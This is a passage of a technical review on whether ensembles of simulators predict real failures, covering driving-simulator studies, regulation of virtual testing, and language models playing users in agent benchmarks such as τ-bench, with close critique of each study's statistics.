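In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tried to predict failures from agreement between simulators. Their method, *digital siblings*, combines general-purpose simulators in place of a digital twin, which can take up to five years to build. Manufacturers rarely share their twins with the smaller companies that do much of their testing.

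The method has five steps, here with BeamNG and Udacity as the siblings:

1. Train the driving model on equal numbers of images from each simulator and from the target vehicle or its twin.
2. Search for difficult roads separately in each simulator. The search program alters roads it has already tried and keeps those on which the car strays furthest from the centre of its lane.
3. Sort the roads into a grid by their number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest bend, so that similar failures fall into the same cell.
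4. Run each simulator's roads in the other simulator, so that both have results for every road.
5. For each cell, multiply the two simulators' failure rates.

Multiplying the failure rates is a less strict version of the unanimity rule. In one cell of roads with three bends, a driving model failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined rate was zero. The model never failed on those roads in the digital twin either, so multiplying had removed a false alarm. However, the product is a poor estimate of how often the car fails. If the car fails on the same half of the roads in both simulators, the combined rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although both simulators give 0.5. The product is more useful for ranking kinds of road by danger.

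Biagiola and colleagues tested three driving models: Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained two versions of each, one on plain simulator images and one on images that another neural network had altered to look like photographs. The searches generated 10,260 tests. The researchers then ran the roads in Donkey, a digital twin of a radio-controlled car one-sixteenth of full size, and compared failure rates cell by cell. The table gives Pearson's correlation with the twin:

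| Driving model | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2 | altered | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | altered | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | altered | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases (in one of them by only 0.005) and the lowest in one. Averaged over all six, the correlation was 0.54 for BeamNG, 0.47 for Udacity and 0.55 for the combination, so adding Udacity to BeamNG raised the average by less than 0.02. The paper tests whether each correlation differs from zero, but not whether the combination's correlation is reliably higher than BeamNG's.

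A second comparison used how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, which also captures near-failures. The pair's figure for each cell was the lower of the two simulators' figures. In all six cases, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation with the twin's failure rates than the pair did, and the pair had a higher correlation than Udacity alone. Using the pair mainly protected against choosing the worse simulator, which has some value because a team without a twin cannot tell which one is worse.

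Combining the simulators helped more when their errors went in opposite directions. The researchers measured how far each driving model's steering differed from an automatic pilot's with perfect knowledge of the road. For the version of Dave-2 trained on altered images, these differences were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin and larger in Udacity. Pooling the differences from both simulators gave a distribution less than half as far from the twin's as the better simulator's alone. Opposite errors also cancel in blends of simulators and in averages of climate models.

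### Searching in several simulators at once

Digital siblings can waste time, because each search may pursue failures that exist only in its own simulator. MultiSim, the method that Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco propose, runs every road in two simulators during the search. It gives each road four scores:

- how far the car strayed in one simulator;
- how far it strayed in the other;
- the difference between these two distances;
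- how different the road is from those already found.

The search favours roads on which the car strays far in both simulators by a similar amount, and which are unlike earlier ones.

The researchers tried every pairing of BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey on three driving models. DAVE-2 uses a conventional image network, ViT uses a transformer (the design behind language models), and TCP combines camera images with a planned path. Each method had six hours per search, or 3.5 hours when testing TCP. The researchers then selected three failures from each grid cell that contained any, and ran each failure five times in every simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure *valid* if the car failed in all of these runs, which means that it occurs in all three simulators.

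On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. But failures from one simulator face a stricter check. To count as valid, they have to recur in two other simulators, while a MultiSim failure has already occurred in two and has to recur in only one more. If every failure had an independent 70% chance of recurring in each further simulator, 70% of MultiSim's failures would be valid, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of those from one simulator. These figures are close to the reported ones, so a gap of this size could appear even if MultiSim searched no better. Failures from digital siblings also have to recur in only one more simulator, and their rate is only five percentage points below MultiSim's.

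The number of valid failures is a better measure of what a search achieves in a fixed time. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found the most valid failures, and MultiSim's best pairing found about as many. Single simulators found more failures in total, but many were invalid. In this case, MultiSim mainly saved the work of checking failures that would not recur.

The averages hide large differences between pairings. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. BeamNG with Udacity did best for TCP, at 80%. For DAVE-2, however, that pairing reached only 55%, a lower rate than BeamNG alone, and found significantly fewer valid failures than either simulator alone. Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), make the benefit look more dependable than it is because they show only the pairing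 of BeamNG and Donkey, with 99% for MultiSim, 90% for digital siblings, 62% for BeamNG and 46% for Donkey.

The researchers suggest that pairing BeamNG with Donkey exposes steering faults because their physics differs, while pairing BeamNG with Udacity exposes vision faults because their images differ. This conjecture is incomplete, since BeamNG's physics also differs from Udacity's. A team with a new driving model would not know in advance which pairing to use.

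MultiSim was also not consistently faster than single simulators. For DAVE-2, BeamNG with Donkey took 40% of the available time to find its first valid failure, while single simulators took 22% to 26%. For TCP, the three pairings took 31% to 41%, while single simulators took 59% to 80%. Most of these TCP differences were not statistically significant.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree about, and skipped those roads to save time. This raised the number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP, but made little difference for the other two models. In their DAVE-2 example, the predicted disagreements lay between roads where the car failed and roads where it passed. A small change in grip or steering can decide the result there, so a real car might well fail on some of the skipped roads.

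### What the agreement rule throws away

The failure on the 70-metre road is not valid under MultiSim's definition, which would treat it as a quirk of the simulators because the car stayed in its lane in Udacity. It would count as real in the study by Biagiola and colleagues, because the car left its lane in Donkey, the simulator they used as a stand-in for reality. If a real car would also leave its lane there, MultiSim's requirement that simulators agree would discard a real failure.

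The three simulators also have a lot in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics. To run identical tests, the researchers had to give all three the same kind of scene, an asphalt road on flat green ground in sunny weather. The ensemble therefore can't reveal failures that occur only in other conditions, such as a lane-keeping model losing the road markings in rain.

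More varied simulators would reduce this problem, but connecting them is difficult. A complete driving system usually works with only one simulator, and researchers would have to match the maps, other vehicles and sensors before they could interpret a disagreement between simulators. Even for lane-keeping, the MultiSim experiments had to run Udacity and BeamNG on separate computers.

### A simple simulator that saves time for a detailed one

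*SimFusion* screens tests in a simple simulator and treats the detailed simulator as correct, so it does not require the simulators to agree. The simple simulators give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, instead of generating sensor readings, and they simplify how the car moves. A test in a simple simulator takes between a quarter and about half as long as in the detailed one.

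The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would give the same result. During a search, a new scenario goes to the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and to the detailed one otherwise.

The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of that agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. Each simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the other's failures. A high agreement rate can therefore be misleading when most tests are easy.

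The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. It also shows how many kinds of failure each method reached, after the researchers had grouped all the failures by similarity:

| Case study | Simple only: failures | Detailed only: failures | *SimFusion*: failures | Detailed only: kinds reached | *SimFusion*: kinds reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
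| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 247 | 60% | 94% |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 | 83% | 100% |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 | 77% | 88% |

The simple simulators found almost no failures by themselves. Adding them to the detailed ones increased the number of failures found more than the number of kinds of failure, because many of the extra failures resembled each other. The number of kinds is more useful to engineers who want to find separate faults.

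Judging by the paper's own experiment, the classifier accounts for only part of the improvement the paper attributes to it. The researchers also tested a version that chose between the simulators at random, and *SimFusion* beat it by 17% in the tests of one driving system and 22% in the lane-change study. On those figures, most of the gain in the lane-change study would have come from simply mixing the simulators. Random choice would have found about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for *SimFusion*.

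These searches all had the same time limit, which didn't include the time for training the classifier. For emergency braking, *SimFusion* needed 44 seconds of search per confirmed failure, compared with about 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours, and spreading that time over six searches raises *SimFusion*'s figure to 62 seconds. *SimFusion* is therefore still faster, at least for a team that reuses the classifier.

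Of these experiments, *SimFusion* comes closest to a comparison using equal amounts of computation, but it tests whether a simple simulator can help a detailed one, not whether several simple simulators can replace it. It also treats the detailed simulator's results as correct, so it counts every failure that appears only in the simple simulator as a false alarm and could not have revealed errors in the detailed one. None of *SimFusion*, MultiSim and digital siblings compares several rough simulators with one detailed simulator using equal amounts of computation and then checks the failures on a real vehicle.

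### Comparisons with physical vehicles

Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier study of three lane-keeping models, in which the Donkey twin and the small physical car produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles. This doesn't show that both cars fail on the same roads, because a model could steer by similar amounts overall but turn too late on different bends. The match is also limited evidence about full-sized vehicles, which handle differently because of their weight and tyres.

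Fremont and colleagues compared a full-sized car on a test track with a detailed simulated twin. More than a third of the selected tests that were unsafe in the twin were safe on the track. They did not test an ensemble of simulators, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether several simpler simulators would have raised more or fewer false alarms.

In *Simulator realism* (2025), Raquel Urtasun argues for a detailed twin. She founded Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and she describes the company's own simulator, Waabi World. In her view, an ordinary simulator is good enough for catching software bugs, but evidence about safety requires one whose realism the developer has measured.

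Comparing overall statistics is not enough, in her view, because a truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for different reasons. In simulation it might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, and on a real highway for scraps of tyre. Waabi therefore uses paired trials. It copies a real drive into the simulator, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface, and then lets the same version of the driving software take over. The simulated truck is free to take a different path, and the other vehicles react to it. The company compares the resulting path with the real one:

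Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi claims a score of 99.7%. Comparing the paths of paired drives is stricter than comparing pass rates, because errors that cancel out in a pass rate still show up as differences between paths. It also tests the whole system at once, including sensors, delays and the truck's movement. But the article does not give the number of paired drives, and its five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, are all ordinary lane changes, exits and merges.

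An average close to 100% can also hide differences that matter for safety. If the gap between the paths is measured as a share of the drive's length, a score of 99.7% on a 500-metre stretch allows an average gap of 1.5 metres. A gap that size along the road may be harmless, but a sideways gap could put a truck in the next lane. An average of 99.7% could also come from a thousand drives of which 997 match perfectly and three do not match at all, and those three might be the dangerous ones.

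Dangerous situations are the hardest to check with paired trials. Urtasun points out that life-threatening accidents happen about once in every 10 million miles of human driving, and that staging them is unethical and often impossible. These are good reasons to use a simulator, but they also leave few real crashes to compare it with. Good results on ordinary drives support the simulator's predictions about crashes only if its models of braking, sensors and other drivers remain accurate in extreme conditions.

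Paired trials could also settle whether several imperfect simulators predict real failures better than one detailed simulator, which the ensemble studies leave open. Urtasun notes that the procedure works for other kinds of simulator, including those based on video game engines. A developer could recreate the same real drives in a detailed digital twin and in several general-purpose simulators, give both approaches the same budget, and count how many of the real failures each predicted.

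### What regulators require of virtual tests

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum in which governments agree on international vehicle regulations. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

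Virtual tests can form part of that evidence, but a high pass rate is not enough. The manufacturer also has to validate the virtual environment by showing that it is suitable for the test. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must "meet strict credibility criteria".

The forum also considered a parallel global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the proposal as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, so a manufacturer could not rely on simulation alone. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises draft guidance for both sets of rules, which explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no obligations. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles on the road and report on their safety, which may reveal failures that the virtual tests missed.

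## Language models posing as users, compared with real users

Researchers can check a simulated customer by replacing it with a real person and keeping everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this with τ-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). τ-bench is the test in which a language model plays the shopper Mei Davis and a program checks the shop's database afterwards. It also includes tasks that involve airline bookings.

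The study changed only who played the customer and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The researchers recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 tasks, in three separate groups that each covered every task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models posing as users, with a success rate of up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the model that gave the highest rate would see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, about two-fifths lower. The 63.6% figure is only an estimate for real customers, because the people were acting from instructions and came from one mostly English-speaking US population.

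### The User-Sim Index

To measure how closely each model resembled the people, the researchers combined six scores into a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

- Communication style covers habits such as politeness and message length.
- Information pattern covers how much the user reveals in each message.
- Clarification covers how often the user expresses doubt or asks for information.
- Error reaction covers emotional language, accusations and changes of approach.
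- Outcome calibration compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users.
- Evaluation compares the ratings that simulated and real users give the agent in a survey afterwards.

The first four scores come from counting words and patterns. If a habit has a value of M among simulated users and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The index averages scores like this within each of the four groups.

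For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators. The *calibration error* is

Σ (share of tasks at level b) × | p_sim(b) − p_human(b) |

where p is the agent's success rate at that level. The index uses 100 × (1 − calibration error). This measure can miss some differences. If the agent fails one task with people and a different task of the same difficulty with the simulator, the two failures cancel out.

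The table shows some of the results. The first row compares the groups of people with one another, so it shows how well a simulator could reasonably be expected to do.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error | Evaluation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
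| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. The separate scores matter because a simulator can do well on one and poorly on another. GPT-4o's style was much less human than GPT-5.1's, but its calibration error was almost as low as the error between groups of people.

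A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it imitates a user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared the index with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Outside the GPT series they found no reliable link, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, above GPT-5 at 72.4. Newer models still score well below people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the index without the survey, on which people score 91.8, GPT-5.5 76.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.1 and Claude Opus 5 69.3.

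### Customers who are too easy to serve

Most simulated customers made the agent's job easier. People wrote very short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", whereas a simulator tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date at once. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, while simulators often politely suggested another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

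The simulators have low recall for difficult behaviour, meaning they miss much of the difficult behaviour that real users show. If an agent never has to ask for an order number or calm an angry customer, testers can't find out whether it would fail at either.

A lower success rate does not prove that a simulator is more realistic, however. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained UserLM on real users' messages. Assistants did substantially worse with UserLM, and the survey attributes this to weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. In the τ-bench study, the agent's success rate also fell below 63.6% with all four models trained specially to imitate people, including UserLM. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this happened because the models could not follow complicated instructions. UserLM, for example,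 sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Most of the failures such a simulator causes will not reveal real weaknesses in the agent.

The people's judgments also differed from the scores given by the program that checks the database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero successful, and 33% of those that scored one failures or only partial successes. The program's scores may sometimes be right, since a customer may not know that the agent broke a shop rule. But even a simulator that reproduced those scores exactly would not show how satisfied real customers would be.

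Asking the simulated customers to rate the agent doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on sounding human and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on completing the task.

### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

The User-Sim Index compares averages, so a simulator could match it with a thousand identical, moderately polite customers. The method that Mehri and colleagues used to find Gemini's missing terse messages compares the whole range of behaviour. They tested 24 simulators on 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants:

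1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each real conversation.
2. The simulator receives this goal and holds a new conversation with an assistant.
3. Another model describes the user's behaviour in both conversations under six headings, such as how the user makes requests, responds to answers and provides background.
4. A program turns the descriptions into numbers and sorts them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
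5. The researchers compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each group, using the forward, backward and Jensen–Shannon divergences.

To check the groups, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Real users also differ from one another. To allow for this, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one from another person who had a similar goal, and measured the divergence between the two sets. That divergence is the floor in the first row below.

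| User | Coding: forward | Coding: backward | Coding: Jensen–Shannon | Writing: Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
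| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users on coding as real users were from one another, and the gap on writing was wider still. The forward and backward figures are similar for most models, which means that they leave out real behaviour and add invented behaviour to about the same extent. (The figures are comparable only within a column. Computed on the same scale, a Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the other two, and these do.)

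UserLM-8b has the lowest divergence on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the conversations in the test, so its result may partly reflect memorization. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, is nearly the best here on coding, yet its index of 46.9 was the lowest in the main results of the τ-bench study. A simulator that behaves realistically when asking for code may therefore be unrealistic when playing an airline customer.

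Some of the gap may come from the assistants rather than the simulated users. The people in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*), while the simulated users talked to a much newer model, Qwen3.5-122B. A user whose code works on the first try has less reason to complain, so even a perfect simulator would probably differ from the WildChat users. The floor doesn't include this effect because both sets of real users talked to the older assistants.

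The simulators resembled one another much more than they resembled real users, as they would if they shared a bias. The divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between two simulators, but at least 0.246 between every simulator and real users. The most similar pairs came from the same model family.

### Mixing two simulators

Mehri and colleagues then tested variety directly. They took pairs of simulators, chose one of the two at random for each conversation, and measured the distance between the mixed conversations and the real ones. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the better member of each pair and for the mixture:

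| Pair | Coding: better member | Coding: mixture | Writing: better member | Writing: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b + gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.537 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| GPT-5.4 + UserLM-8b | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| gemma-4-31B-it + UserLM-8b | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.411 | 0.441 |
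| gpt-oss-120b + UserLM-8b | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.4 mini | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.466 | 0.463 |
| GPT-5.4 + GPT-5.4 mini | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| gemma-4-31B-it + GPT-5.4 mini | 0.297 | 0.295 | 0.520 | 0.507 |
| gpt-oss-120b + GPT-5.4 mini | 0.343 | 0.325 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| gemma-4-31B-it + Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

In nine of the 22 comparisons in the paper's table, the mixture of two simulators was further from real users than its better member, although the abstract states that combining simulators with complementary behaviour brings them closer to real users than either one alone. For writing, three of the eight pairs that included UserLM-8b or GPT-5.4 mini, the two simulators least like the others, did not improve on their members, although the paper reports that these pairs did.

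Every mixture was closer to real users than the average of its two members, as the convexity of the divergence guarantees. Whether it also beat the better member depended on how different the members were and how close they were in quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were almost equally good on coding, so a modest cancelling of errors was enough to put their mixture ahead of both. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less realistic than gemma-4-31B-it and behaved similarly, so mixing them mainly diluted the better simulator. On coding, the mixture of gemma and UserLM-8b improved the most on its members' average, by 0.053, although UserLM's overlapping training data may have helped.

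The best mixture helped only slightly. On coding, it closed 0.020 of the 0.218 gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the floor, or about 9%. On writing, it closed less than 2% of the gap. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the coding divergence by 0.088, so choosing a better simulator helped more than mixing two good ones. The paper tests only pairs of simulators and gives no margins of error for the differences, some of which are tiny.

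Unlike the work above, *VISTA* (2026) counts an agent's failures, but it tests a different kind of variety, in how the simulated customer uses the product. The customer can either send commands directly to the product or click through the screens as a person would. This hybrid customer found up to 42% more distinct agent failures than one limited to a single method. Because these failures occurred in simulation, the figure may include some that real customers would never cause.

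### Attempts to build one better simulator

Most simulated users are chat models, which developers have trained to be helpful and consistent. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this training is the source of the trouble. Before it, a language model has only learned to continue text written by millions of people. They describe such a *pretrained* model as a mixture of personas. If c is the conversation so far and z is the kind of person who might be speaking, the probability of the next message u is

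p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

A language model posing as a user in effect picks a speaker who fits the conversation and writes what that speaker would write. Giving it a sample of someone's real messages narrows the range of speakers. Chat training pushes the model towards a single voice, whichever persona the instructions describe.

Kang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads, conversations with AI assistants and service bookings. The chat versions gave much higher probabilities to their own messages than to the real human ones, while the pretrained models gave similar probabilities to both, as a good model of human writing should. Mehri and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in a preliminary experiment on writing, where a pretrained Qwen model was closer to real users than its chat version.

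Pretrained models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the user wanted. In a *tandem model*, a pretrained model writes several possible messages and a chat model chooses one without rewriting it. Tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity in the study. A persona mixture is like an ensemble inside one model, but all its personas come from the same training text and may share that text's gaps. The measures compare human and simulated messages, so they can't show whether an agent would fail in the same places with simulated users as with real ones.

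Better instructions can also make simulated users more like real ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a user, simulates the conversation, compares it with the real one and then revises the description. Two different simulators supply the feedback, so that the description isn't tailored to just one. After ten rounds, the average fidelity score, assigned by a language model, rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10 with a third simulator that had played no part in the revisions.

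MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues built at Meta, is the most elaborate attempt. They trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to predict the user's next message from 21.2 million examples.
2. It studied 2,155 conversations in which the users had also recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies.
3. It practised many simulation tasks, including one that rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of difficult but realistic behaviour.

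The 13 behaviours include judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and insisting on something the agent has already explained is impossible. In this third stage, a language model scored each conversation on whether the behaviour appeared, came at a suitable moment, sounded natural and fitted the customer's records. Early on, the larger version often described its role ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of playing it, and the researchers halved the reward when this happened. A third of the practice conversations on this task called for none of these behaviours, so that MIMESIS would not become difficult all the time.

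The larger version of MIMESIS scored 80.2 on the five-part index, compared with 73.9 for a version without the behaviour training. Its calibration error was 0.069, the lowest of any simulator in the comparison and similar to the error between groups of people (0.081). Osim-8B, a simulator from another group, scored slightly higher on the index (80.4) and had a more human style, but its calibration error was 0.135.

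The calibration result is uncertain because two papers report the same success rate with people, 63.6%, for different agents. Phan and colleagues report it for GPT-5.5, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues report it for GPT-5.2. If the human results come from the earlier study and the simulated ones from a newer agent, each difference between them is partly due to the change of agent. Success rates of over 82% with the leading chat models posing as users might then partly reflect a better agent, and the match between MIMESIS and people might be partly luck.

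### Nine simulated judges and 283 people

Phan and colleagues also trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another, in the same way, with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, and its average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5. Further coaching based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised it to 31.1.

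The nine-out-of-nine result may not hold for real people, because all nine test users were language models. Suh and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included real people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was a chat model told to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

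People preferred the assistant trained with the human-based simulator to the untrained original 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing chat model to the original only 50.6% of the time, so that training made no detectable difference to them. Yet that assistant had scored 12 to 20 points higher out of 100 than the original with each of five simulators.

The simulated users may not be the only cause of the mismatch. Language models graded the simulated conversations, and the same models had supplied the rewards in training, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those models score highly. The people also worked only on writing, while the simulated conversations covered many subjects. The assistant that people preferred still scored highest with all five simulators. As with some of the robot simulators, the ranking was more reliable than the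 size of the improvement.

Training with a variety of simulated users is an older idea. *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is about training task-oriented dialogue systems with several user simulators. Even if training this way produces a better agent, that would not show that the same simulators can predict how often the finished agent will fail. The same is true of domain randomization for robots.

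### Whether more human behaviour predicts an agent's failures

So far, researchers have shown that they can make simulators look more like people, but they have much less evidence that this makes simulators better at predicting an agent's failures.

In the τ-bench study, simulators that behaved more like people tended to give more accurate success rates, but this pattern comes mostly from the four specially trained models, some of which were poor at both. Across all 16 simulators in the study's main table, the average of the four behaviour scores has a correlation of about −0.65 with calibration error. Without those four, the correlation is about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 models.

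Making a simulator more human in some respects can make its results worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5 mini to correct the differences they had found, and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers describe this as a small first experiment.

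Measures of how realistic simulated users are may themselves be flawed. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of flaw in their simulated users, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them. One flaw, cutting conversations short, improved the scores on some of the researchers' own measures because their unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users did, even though it left the simulated users less time to inspect the work. The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as web apps and games. The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users.

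Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, provide the most direct test. They took 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study and checked whether simulated users led the same agent to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Their own method, CUE, turns the user's side of a past conversation into written instructions for a simulator. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user:

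| Instructions about the user's character | How easily a judge told it from a person (lower is better) | Error in success rate | Match with individual results (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| PPol | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| CUE | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

PPol and CUE were about equally hard to tell from people, but PPol's success rate differed from the real users' rate by 34 percentage points and CUE's by 12. Two of the three methods made the simulator look more human but its results less accurate than giving it no character. When Llama 3.1 8B played the user, every method the study tried for imitating people, including CUE, gave a less accurate success rate than the plain model.

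The last column is a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to successes and failures. A simulator that produced successes at the human rate but on random tasks would score about 0.50, so 0.62 is a modest improvement on chance. The target is below 1, because two people with the same task won't always get the same result. CUE also had the advantage of working from the finished human conversation, which a real forecast would not have. Its training removes most information about the task and the result, but Kantharuban and Mueller can't guarantee that it removes all of it.

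Matching the type of mistake was harder, with a best score of 0.24 when the agent was at fault with both the person and the simulated user. With some simulated users, the agent got stuck on identity checks or unnecessarily handed the customer to a human colleague much more often than it did with people. An engineer who used these results to decide what to fix would spend time on the wrong faults.

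Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. How small that set can be depends on how well the simulator predicts individual conversations. The best simulator in this comparison had a macro-F1 score of 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between simulated and human results. SureSim, which corrects many simulated robot trials with a few real ones, needs a correlation of about 0.5 to reduce the number of real trials when the two sets of results vary equally. The best simulator would therefore not reduce the number of people needed if it ran one conversation per task. Averaging several simulated conversations per task might raise the correlation, as it did for the robots.

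## Tests with varied groups of people

Most of the comparisons so far treated real users as a single group, often English speakers in the United States. But an agent may succeed more often with some people than with others, and a simulator that matches one group can misrepresent another. An ensemble of simulators could replace a varied group of people only if the simulators differed from one another in the ways people do.

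### Four countries and two dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with the shopping tasks from τ-bench, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups. The six American groups were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed two of the harder tasks and two of the easier ones. The table gives the agent's success rate with the American groups and the calibration error in percentage points:

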